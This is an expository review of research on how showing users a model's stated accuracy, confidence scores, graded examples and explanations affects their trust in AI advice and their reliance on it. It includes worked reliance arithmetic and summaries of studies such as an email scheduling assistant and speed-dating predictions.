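# Showing a Model's Accuracy Together with Explanations: Effects on User Trust and Reliance

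## What it means for trust to match a model's accuracy

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to the system's actual reliability. John Lee and Katrina See coined the term, according to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). Their field dealt with operators who had to decide when to leave a task to a machine and when to step in. The idea now shapes much of the research on people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a radiologist who reads a scan next to a program's diagnosis or an office worker who asks a chatbot a factual question. The person makes the final decision, and the arrangement works only if they follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This is hard to do without already knowing the right answer.

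Designers have tried to help users match their trust to a model's accuracy by showing them its measured accuracy, a score for how likely each answer is to be right, sample cases, or an explanation of why the model answered as it did. Testing whether any of this helps takes care, because "accuracy", "trust" and "reliance" each cover several things that don't always match in practice.

### Accuracy

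A classifier is a program, or model, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message, or one of two hundred species for a photograph of a bird. The category it outputs is its prediction. Developers take examples whose right answers people have already recorded, train the classifier on some of them and hold out the rest. The model's accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which its prediction matches the recorded answer. Developers use held-out examples because a model can memorise its training examples and score very well on them, but do badly on anything new.

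Stated accuracy is the figure users are given, normally the model's accuracy on held-out data. Observed accuracy is the share of correct predictions among the cases a user has seen, and perceived accuracy is the user's own estimate of how often the model is right. The three can easily differ. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and each user watches it handle ten cases. By chance alone, about one user in eight will see six or fewer correct predictions, and about one in nine will see all ten correct.

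Accuracy also hides what kind of mistakes a model makes. Take 100 messages, 20 of them spam. One filter flags 25 messages, and 15 of those really are spam. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that deserve the flag, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of all spam that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A more cautious filter flags only 5 messages, all of them spam, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Each filter makes 15 mistakes, so both are 85% accurate. A user who knows only "85%" cannot tell whether to search the junk folder for lost mail or to expect spam in the inbox. (A filter that never flags anything would still be 80% accurate here.)

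### Confidence scores

Many classifiers give each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a score of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every possible score.

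No finite test set can confirm that, so developers approximate. They sort the predictions into bins by score, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average score of those predictions. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average score of 0.95, of which 54 are right (0.90), and the other holds 40 with an average score of 0.75, of which 26 are right (0.65). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) prefers ECE to the plain sum of gaps because weighting by size keeps a nearly empty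 bin from dominating the figure.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that ECE depends heavily on the number of bins and can miss some kinds of miscalibration altogether. If a model's scores are ten points too high on half its predictions and ten points too low on the other half, and both halves land in one bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. A low ECE also doesn't mean the model is good. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) notes that random guessing on a balanced test set gets an ECE near zero. A less extreme case matters more for users. If a model gave every prediction a score of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would add nothing to the stated accuracy.

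### Kinds of explanation

Several kinds of explanation could accompany a spam filter's decision to flag a message. A feature explanation marks the parts of the message that most influenced the prediction, perhaps the word "prize" and a link. An example-based explanation shows similar earlier messages with their known labels. A rule explanation gives a condition that the message met, such as having an unknown sender, a link, and the word "prize". *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that presents a case close to the original that leads to a different output. Here, that might be the same message without the link, which the filter would have let through. A written rationale justifies the prediction in ordinary sentences.

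These explanations differ in how much they reveal. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) separates explanations that name the attributes that mattered from those that show how the model used them. A plain highlight on "prize" only names the word, while a rule also shows whether the word would have been enough by itself or counted only together with the link. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares rationales that a language model (a program that generates text) writes about its own answers with sentences that a fixed template builds from measured feature influences. The template keeps its sentences close to the measurements, but a free rationale isn't tied to them and may read just as well when it misdescribes what drove the prediction.

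*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* also distinguishes justifying a specific decision from teaching people how a model behaves in general, and finds that researchers have largely ignored teaching. Graded examples teach by showing users sample inputs with the model's decision on each, ordered from its most certain decision to its least certain. Users can study them before they see any real cases.

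### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust as a subjective attitude that a person develops over time towards a whole system. Reliance is what the person does with a recommendation, either follow it or override it. Neither guarantees the other. A clerk with two minutes per file may accept advice without trusting it, and a specialist who trusts a system may still override it in a kind of case they know well.

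*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. People overtrust a system when they believe it is more trustworthy than it is, and undertrust it when they believe it is less trustworthy than it is. Because the two are rarely exactly equal, someone has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for tracking trust while people use a system. It subtracts the estimate of the system's trustworthiness from the estimate of the user's trust and diagnoses overtrust when the difference exceeds a threshold set by the designer. If a user believes an 80% accurate model is 90% accurate, that counts as overtrust under a five-point threshold but as calibrated trust under a fifteen-point threshold.

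Calibrated trust differs from calibrated confidence, which is a property of a model's scores. Calibrated trust is a relation between a user and a model, so a user can badly overtrust a model even when its scores are perfectly calibrated.

Much research measures trust with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree that a system is, for example, dependable or competent. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a global self-report gives only the level of trust, while calibration depends on how that level compares with the model's performance. An average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale can't be called too high or too low on its own, and scale points can't be converted into percentages of correct predictions to make the comparison.

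Asking users to estimate the model's accuracy avoids the problem of units, because perceived and measured accuracy are both percentages. But someone who has just read "80%" on a screen may repeat the number without forming any expectation of how often the model will be right. Even a user who sincerely and correctly estimates 80% may have no idea which predictions are wrong.

### Measuring reliance on a hundred cases

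Measures of reliance are based on users' decisions instead of their opinions. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user follows 72 of the 80 correct predictions and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows the model | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| User overrides the model | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the model's, is 86%. This is close to the model's accuracy, so trust appears well matched, but the user would have done better by always following the model. That would have given 80 correct final answers. The user gets 78, by following 72 correct predictions and overriding 6 wrong ones.

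Agreement doesn't measure this because it doesn't depend on which predictions the user followed. By the ranges that Schoeffer and colleagues derive, a user who agrees with 86 of 100 predictions from an 80% accurate model could have a final accuracy anywhere from 66% to 94%. It is 94% if all 14 overrides correct the model's errors and 66% if all 14 replace correct predictions.

Measuring overreliance and underreliance separates those cases. Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, which this user does in 14 of 20 cases (70%). Underreliance is rejecting the model when it is right, which the user does in 8 of 80 cases (10%). Neither rate means much alone, since a user who overrides everything has no overreliance. Researchers do not always measure both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and lists 13 that measured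 overreliance but only 8 that measured underreliance.

Both rates also mix the model's influence with coincidental agreement. A user who would have answered "yes" anyway has not relied on a model that predicts "yes", and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the prediction, and then allow a revision. Suppose the user in the table followed this procedure and was right in 70 cases before seeing any advice. The user's first answers differed from the model's in 30 cases, with the model right in 20 and the user right in 10. The user then switched to the model's answer in 12 of the 20 and in 4 of the 10.

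The switch fraction, which is how often users who first disagreed with the model change their answer to match it, is 16 out of 30, or 53%. It measures influence but combines 12 good switches with 4 bad ones. The user accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer 60% of the time (12 of 20), and kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice 60% of the time (6 of 10). Schoeffer and colleagues caution that asking for a first answer may itself distort behaviour, because people can cling to an answer they have already committed to. Many real decisions also have no separate first step.

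Overreliance can be calculated in different ways. In Raees and Papangelis's list of formulas, it is the number of times the user abandoned a correct first answer for wrong advice, divided by the total number of initial disagreements. By that formula, the user's overreliance is 4 out of 30, or 13%, whereas the definition above gave 70%.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) collects further tests for excessive reliance, which also give conflicting results for this user. Under one test, reliance may be excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right. This user does, accepting 86% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. Under another, it may be excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. This user does not, accepting 70% of wrong suggestions and 90% of correct ones. Under a third, it may be excessive if wrong advice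 overturns correct first answers more often than correct advice fixes wrong ones. This user also passes that test, because wrong advice overturns 40% of correct first answers, while correct advice fixes 60% of wrong ones.

### The objection that calibrated trust is poorly defined

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not, leads to contradictions. The hundred cases contain an example. The user got 70 right alone and 78 with the model's advice. Always following the model would have given 80, which suggests that the user relied on it too little. But 14 of the user's 22 wrong final answers came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying too much.

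They address this difficulty by separating two faults. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the model when the two disagree, which here is 16 out of 30. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses, case by case, between the person's first answer and the model's.

If the cases contain enough clues for this ideal decision-maker to spot every error, the score would be 90, because both answers are wrong in ten cases. If the ideal decision-maker could follow the model in only 16 of the 30 disagreements, as the user did, it would choose 16 correct predictions and score 86. The user's shortfall of 12 points therefore consists of 4 points from following the model too rarely and 8 points from following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues call the 8-point part discrimination loss. Measuring the shortfall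 in points also gives little weight to choices that matter little, since picking one answer over the other hardly changes the expected score when user and model are equally likely to be right.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that measuring trust against trustworthiness depends on three conditions, which better formulas do not remove. Someone must be able to say which outputs are correct, the goals and options must be settled in advance, and the standard of success must stay fixed while the person uses the system, even though advice can change what people want. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it, but the path has no trees for shelter. The storm worsens, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust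 in the tool was justified on distance, but distance was not what mattered most.

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration needs more than a better formalisation. They take the framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues as their example and say it works only when the decision problem is already settled, because it assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark.

That objection seems right, but it limits where the concept applies more than it weakens it. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined decisions with a clear scope. Sorting messages that people have labeled is such a decision, and overtrust and overreliance have definite meanings there once an experimenter says which measure is in use. The objection matters when someone applies a conclusion from such tasks to open-ended advice, where the user may not know what a right answer would look like.

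### Whether to rely, and when

For yes-or-no tasks the arithmetic of the hundred cases generalises easily. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the rate at which the user follows it when it is right, and b the rate at which the user follows it when it is wrong. A final answer is correct if the user followed a correct prediction or overrode a wrong one:

$$\text{final accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. With more than two categories, the formula gives only an upper limit, because someone who rejects a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

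A user beats the model only by overriding more wrong predictions than correct ones. An 80% accurate model makes four times as many correct predictions as wrong ones, so the user's override rate must be more than four times as high on wrong predictions as on correct ones. The user in the example overrode 30% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones, so they could spot errors, but not well enough to beat the model. For a 95% accurate model, the rate must be more than nineteen times as high.

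A user who knows only that a model is 80% accurate might follow it 80% of the time. Without any way to recognise errors, the user overrides predictions at random, so a and b are both 0.8 and final accuracy is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The user's belief about the model is correct and their rate of agreement equals its accuracy, yet they score twelve points lower than someone who accepts every prediction unread. Schoeffer and colleagues do the same calculation for a 70% accurate model followed 70% of the time and get 58%. They also prove that if a user cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones and the model is better than chance, expected accuracy rises linearly with the rate of following. Such a user does best by following every time, which makes their expected accuracy equal to the model's.

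A model's overall accuracy still helps people decide whether to use it at all. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who would be right 70% of the time alone has good reason to use it, while someone who would be right 90% of the time alone has reason not to. But the figure is the same for every case, so it doesn't help them decide when to rely on the model.

To know when to follow a model, users need a signal that changes from case to case with how likely the model is to be right. Calibrated confidence scores can provide this. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy makes 100 predictions. It gives 50 of them a score of 0.98 and gets 49 right, and it gives the other 50 a score of 0.62 and gets 31 right. A user who is right on about 70% of the low-scoring cases could follow the model on the high-scoring cases, rely on their own judgment for the rest, and reach about 84% accuracy overall.

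An explanation has to meet the same demand. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Such an explanation contains no information beyond the input and the prediction. It can help only people who fall short of that ideal, by pointing out something in the input that they would have missed. For example, highlighting "prize" in a message from the user's own village raffle might help, because it shows a reason for the prediction that the user knows is a bad one in this case.

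An explanation that is equally convincing for right and wrong predictions raises both a and b. If it raised a from 0.9 to 0.95 and b from 0.7 to 0.9 for the user in the example, agreement would rise from 86% to 94%, but final accuracy would stay at 78%. An explanation that left a at 0.9 and lowered b to 0.5 would raise final accuracy to 82%, better than the model alone.

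## An email assistant that shows an accuracy gauge and graded examples before first use

Many people expect too much of a new program, and some abandon it when it disappoints them. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether a single screen shown before first use could prepare people for a classifier's mistakes. Their classifier, the Scheduling Assistant, works inside a copy of the Outlook web inbox and looks for sentences where the sender asks to meet. It highlights each one it finds, and clicking the highlight opens a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time already worked out. If the assistant misses a request, the user has to spot it and type in the details.

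In pretests, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers wanted it to do worse than that, so they took 20 real emails and decided in advance that the assistant would classify ten correctly and ten wrongly.

Kocielnik and colleagues reasoned from the expectation-confirmation model, a theory from research on consumers and software. According to the model, satisfaction depends on the difference between what people expected of a product and what they got. Someone who expects 75% accuracy and gets 50% should be less willing to keep using the assistant than someone who expected 50%. Lowering expectations should therefore raise acceptance, whether the bad news is accurate or exaggerated. Kocielnik and colleagues avoided deception, partly because continued use would expose it, although marketing researchers had already manipulated expectations with distorted descriptions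 and one-sided selections of reviews. If the theory is right, a rise in acceptance suggests only that expectations fell. They could have fallen too little or too far to match the assistant's actual accuracy.

### The gauge, the examples and the slider

The researchers based one design on each of three ways people form beliefs about a product: outside information, an understanding of how it works, and direct experience.

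The accuracy gauge shows only the stated accuracy, using a dial half filled with green, the figure 50% and a sentence explaining it.

The graded examples are four sentences in a table, ordered from a clear meeting request down to a sentence that probably isn't one. Blue highlighting marks phrases common in meeting requests, such as a date, place, duration or invitation. Each sentence has a rating from the assistant beside it, in words like "very likely" or "unlikely". A short text explains that the assistant examines each sentence separately and uses meeting-related phrases to help classify it.

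The third sentence is "Can we discuss in the morning?" Most readers would call that a request, but the assistant doesn't classify it as one, probably because it contains so few of the phrases that the assistant looks for. Users can learn from this that the assistant makes mistakes and, more usefully, that it is likely to make them on short, casual requests, so they know which emails to check.

However, the table doesn't include a false alarm, such as the assistant highlighting "Yesterday's meeting was good", a possible error the researchers mention elsewhere. The assistant also appears to be right in three of the four examples, so anyone who took the table as a fair sample would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 75%, which is what people already expected.

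The slider sets how readily the assistant highlights a sentence. Moving it to the right makes the assistant highlight more, so it misses fewer requests but raises more false alarms. Small pictures with green and red dots illustrate the slider's two ends.

### Expectations after reading "50%"

In their first study, Kocielnik and colleagues recruited 150 people on a crowdsourcing platform and analysed responses from the 116 who passed an attention check. Participants tried the assistant on four emails and rated how well they expected it to work, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then saw one of six combinations of the designs and rated their expectations again.

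After the screen, people who had seen the gauge gave an average rating of 6.77, or about 68%, while the rest gave 7.92, or about 79%. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the gauge brought expectations closer to the truth. But people who had just read that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to be right about two-thirds of the time. Their average before the screen was 7.66, so their expectations moved only about a third of the way to 50%.

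The comparison also slightly overstates the gauge's effect. Every group received some preparation, and the slider never appeared alone, so everyone who did not see the gauge saw the graded examples. That group's average rose from 7.38 to 7.92. The researchers did not test this rise, and it may be chance. Still, these results give no sign that graded examples lowered expectations, although their designers meant them to convey that the assistant could err.

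The examples did make participants feel that they understood the assistant better. On a seven-point scale, participants rated whether they understood how it decides and what mistakes it is likely to make. The average was 5.90 with the examples and 5.44 without them. Participants never predicted what the assistant would do with a new sentence, so it is unknown whether their actual understanding improved. The slider raised their sense of control from 4.67 to 5.62, while the gauge lowered it slightly, from 5.49 to 4.96.

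### Two assistants with the same accuracy

For the second study, the researchers built two versions of the assistant that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. They recruited 400 new people, of whom 325 passed the attention checks, and had each handle 20 emails with one version.

| | High-precision version | High-recall version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
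| False alarms | 2 | 8 |
| Missed requests | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Precision | 5/7 = 71% | 5/13 = 38% |
| Recall | 5/13 = 38% | 5/7 = 71% |

People preferred the high-recall version to the high-precision version. The researchers had predicted the reverse, in line with a common belief among designers that false alarms annoy users more than misses do. Perceived accuracy after the task averaged 7.09 for the high-recall version and 5.75 for the high-precision version, a difference of about 13 percentage points, although both versions were right half the time. Acceptance, an average of five ratings such as "I would use the Scheduling Assistant if it was available", was 5.65 for the high-recall version and 5.12 for the high-precision version on a seven-point scale.

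Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this preference to the effort of recovering from each kind of mistake. A user can ignore a false highlight at a glance, but after a missed request they have to read the email closely and enter the meeting by hand. The researchers don't claim that people always prefer false alarms to misses. In a film recommender, for example, users can easily spot a bad recommendation but don't notice when a good film is left out.

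That explanation is plausible, but two features of the design complicate it. First, the counts in the table imply that 13 of the 20 emails contained a request in the high-precision version and only 7 in the high-recall version. People using the high-precision version therefore had more meetings to schedule in total, as well as more to schedule by hand, and the extra work may explain some of their dissatisfaction.

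The wording of the question may also explain part of the apparent distortion in perceived accuracy. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meetings", which a careful reader could take as a question about recall. On that reading, people who used the high-recall version were almost exactly right, since they answered 71% and its recall was 71%. People who used the high-precision version overestimated its recall, answering 58% when it was 38%.

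### When preparation raised acceptance

The second study also included people who started the task without seeing any of the three designs. Across both versions of the assistant, their acceptance afterwards (5.25) was not significantly different from that of people who had seen one (5.40). Seeing a design made no significant difference with the high-recall version. With the high-precision version, acceptance was significantly higher among people who had seen a design (5.23) than among those who had not (4.56).

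This pattern fits the expectation-confirmation model. People began with expectations of about 75%. The high-precision version fell well short of that, but the high-recall version seemed to come close, so it left little disappointment to prevent.

The results for the single designs fit the model less well. Among users of the high-precision version, acceptance fell during the task by 0.81 points without preparation, by 0.29 with the gauge and by 0.17 with the slider. The slider's effect was significant, the gauge's was only weakly significant (p < 0.1), and the graded examples had no significant effect. The most reliable benefit therefore came from the slider, the design that gave no accuracy figure. The slider had raised people's sense of control in the first study, which may have made them more forgiving without changing what they expected. It apparently gave them no real control, because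 the assistant's classifications during the task depended on which version the researchers had assigned to each person.

The groups in these comparisons were small, with 16 people for the gauge and 18 for the slider. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers left out everyone who saw a combination of designs, because those groups already differed in acceptance before the task, so the study can't show how a gauge and graded examples together affect acceptance.

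Participants who had seen a design were not significantly more accurate or faster at handling the emails than those who had not. The researchers did not report overreliance, which here would mean acting on a false highlight or overlooking a request that the assistant had missed. But people spent only about 15 seconds on the preparation screen, and the researchers were testing whether such brief preparation could reduce disappointment. It probably did for the version that disappointed people.

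### Which mistakes people hold against a model

Equally accurate models can seem to differ in accuracy, and the consequences of their mistakes are only one reason. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) held the consequences constant and varied how easily people could recognise the mistakes. Participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each with a classifier's verdict, and said whether they agreed with the verdict. Ten sentences were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were impossible ("I am going to buy a new cheap one"). Three invented classifiers each got 8 of the 30 wrong, an accuracy of 73%. One made all its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones, and the third on impossible ones.

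With 45 people per classifier, perceived accuracy averaged 66% when the classifier's mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones. Participants received no feedback, so a mistake could count against the classifier only if they recognised it, and several wrote that they agreed with the classifier when in doubt. One classifier was right on only two in ten of the impossible sentences, but people agreed with it on those sentences 67% of the time.

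"Can we discuss in the morning?" is an easy sentence in this sense, because a person sees the request at once. The cases that are doubtful for the assistant therefore differ from those that are doubtful for the user, and examples graded from clear to doubtful for the model can end with mistakes that look foolish to a human. A designer who shows these mistakes is being honest about the kind of error most likely to lower people's opinion of the model.

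This may also lower their use of it, but that is less certain. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten demonstrations of an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Much like graded examples, the demonstrations ran roughly from the simplest diagram to the most complex, or the other way round. One, three or five of them failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

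More failures led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25). This may be because, unlike in the laptop and jacket experiment, Anthis and colleagues gave everyone a summary of the demonstrations, including the percentage of errors, so people did not have to rely on the mistakes they had noticed.

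The bids also changed surprisingly little. Someone who treated the demonstrated success rate as the chance of success and bid the expected value would have offered 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but actual bids dropped by only 6. People may have bid low overall because they were wary of losing money or doubted they could write the instructions well, but those reasons don't as easily explain why the bids differed so little. As with the gauge, people adjusted in the right direction, but by much less than the evidence warranted.

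### Errors that people can learn to predict

A user who knows a model's accuracy still has to work out which of its predictions are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They proposed two properties that affect how easily users can learn this boundary. A boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description, such as "the model errs on young patients with low blood pressure". It is stochastic if the description holds only some of the time, so that the model is sometimes right on those patients or sometimes wrong on others.

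They tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the recommendation of an AI system called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance that Marvin was right exceeded 80%. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not get better at the task and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

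The study recruited 25 workers for each condition. Workers scored higher when one combination of features described the AI's errors (say, red squares) than when it took two (red squares or small circles). Scores generally fell as objects had more visible features. In one worker's task, the AI, called Marvin, was wrong about all small circles. The worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. Only after another mistake on a red one did the worker treat all small circles alike. Most of that worker's wrong decisions came before about the forty-fifth object.

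Workers found stochastic errors harder to learn. When Marvin was always right outside the described group and wrong 70%, 85% or 100% of the time inside it, workers improved with practice. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the group and 15% of the time outside, only about half of them chose the better action, and they barely improved. The best strategy in every condition was to press the button inside the group and accept everywhere else. Even with 15% errors outside the group, accepting there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

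By this standard, the meeting assistant is a difficult case. It misses requests that contain few of the usual phrases and wrongly highlights other sentences that contain many of them. Its errors involve two combinations of features, and the four graded examples show only one.

### Choosing examples that teach

Designers can pick introductory examples by judgement, and other researchers have introduced a skin-lesion classifier with good, bad and distorted examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) developed an algorithm to choose the examples. They assume that a person starts with some habit of relying on the model or not, and that each example overrides this habit for cases similar enough to it. The algorithm builds the lesson step by step, each time adding the example, with a surrounding region of similar cases, that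 would most reduce the errors the person and the model make together.

They prove a limit on how much this step-by-step method can lose compared with the best possible set of the same size. If L is the loss, meaning the total error of the person and model together, then

$$L(\text{chosen set}) \le \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right) L(\text{best set}) + \tfrac{1}{e}\, L(\text{no teaching})$$

where 1/e is about 0.37. Suppose the pair would make 30 errors without teaching and 10 after the best possible lesson. The chosen examples then lead to at most 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 30, or about 17 errors. The guarantee applies only if all cases in a region call for the same choice between person and model, and only if people learn in the way the researchers assume.

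People did so about half the time. In the experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some of eleven topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples that the algorithm had chosen. For each one, they answered the question, saw whether they and the AI were right, compared two contrasting cases at the edge of the region, and wrote down a rule. Another 50 studied examples chosen by LIME, a method for finding the words that most influence a prediction. The last 50 had no lesson but, unlike the other two groups, had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding.

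The average score, which measured word overlap with the correct answer, was 58.2 with the algorithm's examples, 57.6 without teaching and 52.9 with LIME's examples. Overall, the lesson with the algorithm's examples only made up for not seeing the AI's answers. But 25 of the 50 workers taught with those examples wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of 50 taught with LIME's, and those 25 scored 62.8 while the other 25 scored 53.5. That gap may overstate the benefit of a correct rule, because careful workers would probably write better rules and answer better anyway. Most of the other 25 had generalised too widely or too narrowly. For example, one wrote that the AI was good at "people" when the right group was musicians.

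### Telling people the rule

If half of all learners draw the wrong lesson from good examples, a designer can write the lesson out for them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) combined this approach with an accuracy statement. The study tested 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and birds. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's predictions and read that it was 90% accurate. A third group also saw a description of the AI's performance whenever a case belonged to a group on which it did badly, as 10 of the 30 cases did.

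With the descriptions, people corrected more of the AI's errors in the groups described and relied on it more elsewhere, where it was more accurate. Both changes could raise final accuracy, but the effect depended on whether the failures were already obvious and whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the AI's was wrong. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly, so the benefit would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

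Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the writing of such rules. Their method finds groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. In one experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. Everyone first saw a card showing the AI's overall accuracy (78%) and its accuracy on subgroups, such as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. Some then took lessons, each with an example, feedback and a description of the example's group.

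People who had only the card were right 77.2% of the time with the AI's help, slightly below the AI alone (79.0%). Those who also took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, significantly more often than those with only the card. It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. People who took simpler lessons, with examples and feedback from groups found by another method, were right 80.4% of the time, and with about 50 people per group, the difference from 82.6% could be due to chance.

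The same approach failed on exam questions answered by GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. Accuracy was 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They found patterns worth teaching, since in some subjects the model made at least one error for every two correct answers. But when they scored how well automatic methods recovered such known patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5, the 2023 method averaged 3.25 at best, and asking a stronger language model to describe the errors came close to 4. The patterns also depend on the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, five skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and only one for its successor GPT-4o, so lessons about one model may not apply to the next.

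They also objected to the measure. A person may realise that the model is probably wrong and still not know the answer, so a lesson can work without raising the score. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, taught them the patterns from the 2023 experiment, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's errors. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, the questions were the same both times, and no comparison group answered twice without the lesson.

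The averages also hide some subjects in which people's judgements of the model got worse. The share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% on questions of general fact, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where judgements got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them.

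## Speed-dating predictions and the conflict between stated and observed accuracy

When a model's stated accuracy conflicts with the accuracy its users observe, they must decide how much weight to give each figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both figures in three experiments with 3,793 online workers.

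The workers predicted whether participants in real speed dates wanted to see their date again. For each prediction, the workers read a profile that gave the participant's age, field of study, what the participant valued in a partner, and how the participant had rated the date on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. After answering, the workers saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

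In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 speed dates. One group received no accuracy figure, and the others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases. They then picked 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so the groups differed only in what they were told about accuracy. After the first 20 dates, each person saw their own score and the model's. The model's score was always 16 out of 20, or 80%. The participants were not told which predictions had been wrong.

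### Before and after the feedback screen

Yin and colleagues report the effect size as eta squared, the share of the variation between people that stated accuracy accounts for.

| | First 20 dates | Last 20 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-rated trust (1 to 10) | 4.9% | 0.8% |

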